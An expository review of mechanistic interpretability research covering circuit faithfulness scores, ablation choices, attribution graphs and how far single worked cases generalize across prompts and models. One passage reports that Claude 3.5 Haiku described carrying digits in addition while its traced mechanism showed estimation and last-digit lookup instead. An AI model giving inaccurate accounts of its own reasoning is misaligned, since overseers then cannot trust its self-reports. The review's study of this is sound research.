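A small example shows how the last change can affect the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both total 5, so the circuit scores 100% if we divide one total by the other. If we score each prompt separately, the circuit gets 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

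The example also shows how an average can hide failures, since the circuit scores 100% on average but matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit's scores also vary widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent.

The score was above 100% or below zero with some combinations of choices. If Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit with those choices, they might have trusted it less or included different edges. Researchers also can't rely on common practice, because no two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared used the same method.

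Even when a network's algorithm is known, its correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation used. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a program, so every step was known. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt, so replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information and breaks the program, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had scored three automatic discovery methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods themselves used activations from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the methods and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

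Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the behaviour we want to explain.

### Scoring components or edges

Researchers often describe a circuit as a set of edges but test it as a set of components. A component-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any head or MLP layer that has at least one edge in the circuit, while an edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit. If only one of a head's 100 outgoing edges is in the circuit, a component-level test also keeps the other 99.

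The scoring method can greatly change the measured accuracy. Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions, first alone and then at the component level. Component-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. In the largest model, the shared edges alone were right only 12% of the time, but by component-level scoring they formed a nearly complete circuit.

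Component-level scoring can also give the lower number, as it did in Miller and colleagues' test, perhaps because some of the extra edges favoured the wrong name. The logit difference, which they measured, would be more sensitive to this than accuracy. Both studies recommend testing edges before making claims about them.

Other researchers have tried to replace scores with formal tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines three. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other. In the independence test, the model's performance without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. The minimality test checks whether any edges can be removed from the circuit without significantly changing its performance. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict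 tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary.

A circuit that passed all three tests would be better supported than one with only a high score. But other minimal circuits could still exist, because minimality only means that a circuit has no unnecessary edges of its own. For example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each a minimal circuit for $\min(f_1+f_2, 1)$.

### Which assumptions would single out one explanation

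Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. If we know only that two numbers multiply to 6, neither number is identified. If we also assume that one of them is 2, the other must be 3. That conclusion depends on the assumption being true, which further measurements of the product cannot check.

For circuits, the data are the results of ablations and patches. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists assumptions that researchers would need to infer a mechanism from these results. With activation patching, the chosen components must include every causal path, the patch must not activate a path that is normally dormant, and the metric must measure the behaviour in question. With SAEs, the dictionary must recover the model's own features and miss none that matter, and each feature must stand for one concept and not split into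 simpler ones. Several of these assumptions have failed in at least some tests. For example, patches have activated dormant paths, and dictionaries have changed with the random seed.

To see how often researchers state such assumptions, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers, among them the work by Bricken and colleagues on SAEs and by Dunefsky and colleagues on transcoders. They coded each paper on four points:

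| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim, and on what basis? | 2 explicit claims without a stated basis, 8 implicit claims |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether the claim could be false? | None fully, 3 in part, 7 not at all |
| Does a good score stand in for the missing assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

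The two papers that separated scores from assumptions, including Makelov and colleagues' study of dormant pathways, were both written to show how such scores can mislead.

The audit is too small to show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and a single person coded them. Two other people then coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. But they worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title, where such a section could hardly appear. They also agreed on whether assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers. The audit does support the claim that some of the field's most influential papers leave readers to work out the assumptions for themselves.

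Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. Readers would then know which rival explanations the authors had excluded by experiment and which by assumption, though the circuit still might not be unique.

Some uses of a circuit don't require it to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or allows someone to control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. When Marks and colleagues removed gender features from a classifier, it didn't matter whether another list of features would have worked as well. An alternative circuit would matter if someone removed a circuit for a dangerous behaviour and assumed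 that the model had no other way to produce it.

### From components to features

The circuits from GPT-2 and Pythia consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers. Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits of features vary in the same way. They suggest that features might reduce the ambiguity, because a component that has several functions can appear in a circuit for reasons unrelated to the task.

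Feature-level analysis could also reveal differences that a component-level study misses. If an edge carries one set of features for rare tokens and another for common ones, a test that keeps or removes the whole edge won't detect the difference. The finding that Pythia uses one mechanism for both kinds of token holds at the level of components but might not hold for features.

The results apply most directly to feature circuits that researchers select by a threshold and test by ablation. In their work on sparse feature circuits, Marks and colleagues either kept whole nodes or replaced them with their averages. Their faithfulness scores are therefore component-level, with features as the components, and do not test the edges in the published diagrams. Arora and colleagues' work suggests that leaving out the edges can matter, since the connections in their circuits were much less sparse than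 the neurons.

Attribution graphs differ in that a formula gives one set of edge weights for a given model, prompt and dictionary, with no search for a subset that reproduces the output. Researchers still choose the dictionary beforehand and decide how to prune and group the graph afterwards. SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn largely different features, so two graphs of the same output could have mostly different nodes. They might still describe the same steps, as the Pythia circuits did with different edges.

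Makou and colleagues' procedure suggests a way to test how much a model's graph depends on the dictionary. A researcher could train several dictionaries for one model, draw a graph of the same prompt with each, and look for groups of features that recur in most of the graphs. The researcher could then steer the corresponding groups to check whether they have the same effects. The Dallas graphs built on transcoder features and on neurons are similar, but they come from different models, so they don't show how much a single model's graph would change with another dictionary.

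## What a single worked case can support

Researchers mostly report feature circuits as worked cases, each with one prompt, one graph and a few steering experiments. To get from such a case to a claim about the model, they need an argument of this kind:

1. On this prompt, the graph shows a path from the input to the output through certain features.
2. Steering those features in the original model changes the output as the graph predicts.
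3. The same features play the same role on other prompts.
4. Therefore the model works this way in general.

The first two premises concern a single prompt. If they hold, they are enough to show that a phenomenon exists, such as a language model reaching an answer through an intermediate step it doesn't write down. One such case refutes the claim that models never do this, but it doesn't show how often they do.

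Suppose a path occurs on a share $p$ of all prompts for a task. The path then appears on all of $n$ randomly drawn prompts with probability $p^n$. At the 95% confidence level, finding the path on one random prompt rules out only shares below 5%. Finding it on ten out of ten rules out shares below 74%, and it takes 59 out of 59 to rule out shares below 95%. A prompt that a researcher picked because its graph was easy to read is not a random draw, so the third premise needs evidence from other prompts.

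### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Later studies put the same question to other models. Haiku may have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it may have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

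In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both promote "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features and partly directly. The graph also has direct positive edges from the Dallas features to "Austin", so it contains both the two-step path and a shortcut.

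The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of steering, so they couldn't fit the groups to the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" mostly unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

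These results would also fit if the Texas features were simply part of a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, since suppressing them would then damage the answer too. To test this, the researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph with California features. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

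A memorized link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect this answer. Some later part of the model must take the state as input and produce that state's capital. The swap also gives a little support to the third premise, because features found on one prompt did the same job on another. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with other places. In some cases, all involving places other than U.S. states, they had to inject the new features more strongly, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

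A successful swap with strong steering shows that the two-step path can determine the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on that path. Suppose the path adds 1 logit to "Austin" and the shortcut adds 3. Replacing Texas with California at normal strength gives "Sacramento" 1 logit and leaves "Austin" with 3, so the answer stays the same. At four times the strength, "Sacramento" gets 4 logits and becomes the answer, even though the shortcut normally contributes more than the path.

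Hanna and colleagues found that the same swap worked in Gemma 2, so two quite different models can use a state as an intermediate step. A third method, ACC++, gives a different picture of Gemma 2 and needs no replacement model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used it to trace the prompt. For each attention head that matters to the answer, ACC++ searches for the earlier components that made the head attend where it did, then repeats the search for the heads among those components.

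In the ACC++ trace, an MLP at the final word "is" makes a head in layer 18 look for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and copies information about Austin forward. The description of the trace doesn't mention Texas. This need not contradict the graph with Texas features, because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP's output. The MLPs at "Dallas" could have computed the state and its capital before the head attended there. But a reader who saw only this trace might well conclude that the model goes from Dallas to Austin without using Texas as an intermediate step.

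### 36 + 59

Researchers have gone furthest beyond a single prompt in studying addition. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95 and found that the model computes the answer's last digit and its approximate size separately.

In the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed a lookup feature that is active for this pair, which in turn feeds features for sums ending in 5. In the roughest path, a lookup feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path has intermediate precision. The paths meet in features that promote 95.

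The last digit and the estimate together determine the answer, though neither is enough alone. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the answer is the one nearest to it. Here the estimate is 92, so the answer is 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away.

Steering confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the features for a final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path, including the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the features for numbers near 30 and near 59 did the opposite. Reversing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5, as expected if the model still had an estimate but no exact last digit.

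The specific wrong answers are harder to explain. Steering produced two, 98 and 91, and only 98 fits the simple explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. Even 98 requires a further assumption, because 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. Ameisen and colleagues suppose that other features for the size of the sum kept the tens digit at 9. They warn against reading much into matches like the one for 98.

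To see whether the circuit extends to other sums, the researchers returned to the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 that they had used to label features. They kept every feature that was active on at least 10 of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. Most connections made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 get input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The general order was the same as in the single graph, from features for one number to features for a pair and then to features for the sum. The smaller 18-layer model had the same structure.

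The extension is much better evidence for the third premise than a handful of extra graphs would be, because its prompts cover every two-number sum in that range rather than a selection. But the steering experiments tested the circuit for 36 + 59 in Haiku itself, whereas the extension uses virtual weights, which belong to the replacement model and leave out what attention carries. The extension therefore shows that the replacement model adds consistently, and it relies on the steering results to connect this with Haiku.

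Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in text with no plus sign. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This directly tests the third premise on text that has almost nothing in common with the original prompt.

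A feature can have different effects in different contexts. Given the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, as they would in a plain sum, but features that recognize the type of expression also lead it to use the 9 as an intermediate result. Finding the same feature active on a new prompt therefore doesn't establish that it has the same role there.

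When asked how it had got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for the prompt that drew this explanation had the same features as before, and showed the model estimating the sum and working out its last digit, but not carrying. If the graph is right, this one case is enough to refute the claim that models always describe their own methods correctly.

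### Replacing attention in GPT-2

The graphs for Dallas and addition both keep the attention patterns fixed, so neither explains why the model attended to particular tokens. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a post of 17 November on the forum LessWrong, describes a method that replaces the attention units as well as the MLPs. The method aims to find the features that produce one chosen behaviour of GPT-2.

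The method uses three kinds of transcoder at every layer. One replaces the MLP, another replaces the values that attention heads copy, and a third replaces the queries and keys that determine where the heads attend. The last kind consists of two networks, which learn separate features for queries and for keys. For head $h$, they compute

$$\hat q_{t,h} = b^Q_h + \sum_i a^Q_{t,i}\,u^Q_{i,h}, \qquad \hat k_{s,h} = b^K_h + \sum_j a^K_{s,j}\,u^K_{j,h}, \qquad \hat S_{h,t,s} = \frac{\hat q_{t,h}\cdot \hat k_{s,h}}{8}$$

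where $a^Q_{t,i}$ is the activation of query feature $i$ at position $t$, $u^Q_{i,h}$ is the vector this feature writes for the head, and $b^Q_h$ is a constant. The symbols for the keys have the same meaning at position $s$. The result $\hat S_{h,t,s}$ is the score for attending from $t$ to $s$. The 8 is the square root of 64, the length of a query vector in GPT-2.

As in QK attribution, multiplying out the attention score gives one term for each pair of features, but here the features are trained to reproduce attention patterns. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more in the later layers. With 15 active at each position, any two positions have only 225 feature pairs. Each feature also has a separate vector for every head in its layer, so one feature can influence where several heads attend.

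A circuit of this kind can show why a head attended to one word rather than another, a step missing from the graph for "Aunt Sally". However, the first premise now depends on more approximations. An error in a reconstructed attention pattern changes what the head copies, which changes the input to every later transcoder.

Query and key features also have to be interpreted and tested differently. A list of promoted tokens makes sense for features that add to the residual stream, but a query or key feature acts directly only on an attention score. To support the second premise for such a feature, a researcher would have to remove it from the original model and check that the head attends less to the relevant word, and then that the answer becomes less likely. As in the other two cases, a circuit for one behaviour could then show that GPT-2 contains the mechanism, but researchers would have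 to test more prompts to learn how widely GPT-2 uses it.

### How the prompts were chosen

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The cases they published are successes, which they call existence proofs and describe as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does on the prompt.

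A low success rate matters more because failures aren't random. Graphs tend to fail in particular cases, such as when the decisive step is a choice of where to attend. Suppose half of all prompts depend mainly on features and half mainly on attention, and that the graph is readable for 45% of the feature prompts and 5% of the attention prompts. The overall success rate is then 25%, but 90% of the readable graphs come from feature prompts. Someone who knew only the published cases would conclude that attention rarely decides an answer.

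This kind of selection affects the third premise more than the first two. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to choose each case before running its validation experiments, so they did not pick cases for their steering results. A reader can therefore accept what the experiments show about each prompt without assuming the prompts are typical.

The rhyming study in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" shows how a random sample can improve on a single case. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This case refutes the view that a language model always improvises a line and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

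The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the CLT may lack features for some of the planned words. The researchers then injected a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The new line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

The 70% is a rate from an unselected sample, but it measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers inserted. It could be high even if the model rarely planned by itself. To estimate how often the model plans by itself, one would have to draw poems at random and suppress whatever planned words were already active.

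### One task, several circuits

If a task has a single mechanism, a circuit found on some of its prompts should also work on the others. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests this on four tasks and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B), using circuits made of attention heads, MLP layers and the edges between them.

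First they deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then names one of the boxes, and the model has to supply the object inside it. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on its own task and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

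The mixed circuit appears to combine two circuits. It shared about 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. A circuit can therefore have a high faithfulness score over a set of prompts even if the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. The usual method can't detect this, because it averages each edge's score over all prompts before choosing the edges.

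Next, they made several variants of each task by changing the grammar, the subject matter or the number of items. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They counted a transfer as a failure if one variant's circuit did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than random variation could explain.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
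|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name ("Mary" or "John") | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. But three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. Repeated sequences always transferred, which agrees with Makou and colleagues' finding that Pythia uses the same mechanism to copy rare and common tokens. How far one can generalize from a case therefore depends heavily on the task.

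A failed transfer also doesn't prove that the mechanisms are different. On entity binding in Qwen2.5, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But the circuits changed gradually as the positions moved further apart, which looks more like one mechanism that shifts across positions than a switch between two. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

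As a remedy, they group the prompts by which edges matter on each one, then find a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanism differs, which still need testing.

Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every prompt instead of averaging. Their task was to choose between two names, with the names in two orders and the prompt in 15 wordings, and they measured how much the circuits overlapped. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear clusters, one for each order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia 160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. A researcher who varied only the wording might conclude that GPT-2 small uses one circuit throughout, and would miss that the circuit changes with the order of the names.

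In both GPT-2 clusters, the same head in layer 9 copies the correct name to the output, but it receives quite different signals in each. On "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name in the pair, "Kelly". Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and the layer-9 head responds to this mark. On "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first of the two names, "Justin", so the mark doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

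The claim that this head supplies the name therefore holds for both kinds of prompt, but an explanation of how it finds the name holds for only one. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters. A language model both wrote and judged the descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had one that passed a test requiring little more than a better-than-chance fit.

### Other languages and wider text

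Translating a prompt changes its words but keeps the task the same. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and compared the graphs. The feature groups that seemed independent of language contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. Comparing pruned graphs would therefore have missed half of the features active in all three languages, although activity alone does not show that a feature matters.

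Steering gave stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the features for opposites in all three languages with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. They had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, but the change took effect at about four times normal in every language.

On the task with two names, Franco and colleagues found both shared and language-specific signals in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names, then by language within each order. Circuits for closely related languages were more alike, but that finding rests on only six pairs of languages.

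Such comparisons can also underestimate how general a mechanism is. Because dictionaries split concepts, two prompts may activate different features that have the same function, as with the twelve prompts ending in "during". Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generalization they find as a lower bound.

A wider range of text often reveals unexpected behaviour too. Anthropic's tool HeadVis displays what an attention head does across ordinary text instead of on one set of prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points to several heads whose original descriptions were too narrow. Researchers first described one head as producing the next item in an ordered series, such as the next number. On general text, it also copied words, made comparisons and completed acronyms. Another head, which copies the answers to multiple-choice questions, also enumerates the items in a list.

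Luger and colleagues found that a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku previously linked to the width of lines of text has several distinct behaviours, so the earlier description was wrong to treat that as its only job. A mechanism for selecting answers, which earlier work had studied on multiple-choice questions, turned out to operate on a much broader range of text, so its description was correct but too narrow. They conclude that what a head does on a narrow task is rarely a good guide to what it does in general, and that it isn't always easy to say how the two differ.

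This doesn't undermine a circuit as an account of its own prompt. The head can continue a series when the prompt calls for it. But a researcher who applies the label "series head" to the same head in another graph may misread that graph.

### Planning across model sizes

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* extended the study of planning from a single couplet in Haiku to sets of prompts in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The paper counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepares for it (backward planning).

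The simplest test is the choice between "a" and "an". In "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy on prompts that require "an" improved with size beyond that, and only the largest model got more than 80% of them right.

The researchers used a fixed rule to identify planning features instead of picking them by hand for each prompt. A feature counted if it was active at the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They set these features to zero on prompts that a model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Both changes had almost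 no effect on prompts that call for "a".

On its own, the graph for "accountant" would have suggested that the model chooses its articles by planning the noun. The wider test supports this for "an", but not for "a", which the model can produce by default. It also shows that the planning features work partly through other features, because their effects became much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed.

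Couplets gave a less favourable result. The researchers generated 985 opening lines and had each model write the second line. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened features for a new one. The largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is good evidence of forward planning.

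To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each line and compared how easily the steered and original wordings led to the new rhyme. They found no difference. The models had carried the rhyme sound forward but had not built a sentence toward it, unlike Haiku, which built its line toward the word "rabbit". In a few couplets, larger models did seem to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

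The study concludes that these models have no single circuit for planning. They seem to learn to plan separately for each task, starting with tasks that are common or that matter most in training. The rabbit case still shows that a language model can plan a line of verse, but it doesn't establish that other models do so, or that a model that plans in one task also plans in others.

### What licenses a wider claim

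Researchers in causal inference who transport a finding from an experiment to another setting have to say how the two settings differ and why the difference leaves the mechanism unchanged. Applying the same requirement here makes the third premise more precise, because the answer depends on the kind of prompt the claim is meant to cover.

In the Dallas circuit, a prompt about another state activates different state features, and the swap with California tested that change. Extending the result to another city in Texas requires only that the city's name also activate the Texas features, which is easy to check. A new wording is harder to cover because it may change where the heads attend, and the usual steering experiments hold attention fixed. Results from GPT-2 show that even the order of two names can change what a head responds to. A claim about all ways of asking for a state capital therefore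 needs tests with different wordings, preferably without freezing attention.

The number of prompts matters as well. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. They define a quantity $D^*$, the average evidence that one intervention provides against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. To keep the risk of wrongly asserting the claim below $\alpha$, a researcher needs on average at least

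$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, for example, this is about 300. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of interventions is enough, because some rival mechanism would give exactly the same results.

One test by He and colleagues uses the same task with two names. They take the outputs of a set of attention heads from a prompt with a different answer, insert them at the last token, and count a success if the model switches to that answer. A set counts as a circuit if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. A set with a true rate of 89% doesn't qualify, but it will still exceed 90% in about a third of 100-prompt samples. When the best set was just below the threshold, they found that relying on the measured rate from 100 prompts led to a false claim in 38% of cases.

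Using methods that control this risk, researchers certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. The claims concern the kind of prompt the researchers sampled, so even a certified circuit may not extend to other kinds.

Applying a finding to another model raises the question of what counts as the same circuit. The tenth head of a layer in one model has no special relation to the tenth head in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways parts of two models can correspond. They may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

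Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds for each. These heads appeared at nearly the same stage in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), but their positions varied much more. Studying one Pythia model would therefore tell us when such heads form in the others, but might not tell us which layer contains them. The study measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

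Circuits can vary in size even between models that differ only in their random seed. He et al. compared ten training runs of one language model on the task with two names. The runs were similarly accurate, but some needed only one attention head to carry the answer, others two, and others at least three. "A few heads carry the answer" would be true of every run, but specifying two heads would make it true of only some.

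By this standard, the Dallas result has carried over to other models in function and partly in its connections. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 all have units for Texas that help produce "Austin", although Llama's units are neurons and the other two models' are learned features. A review on Neuronpedia reports that independent versions of the method have reproduced many of the original findings on other models. Such replications make it less likely that a finding is peculiar to one model or dictionary. But if each group repeats the same few prompts, the replications add little evidence about how any of the models behaves on other prompts.
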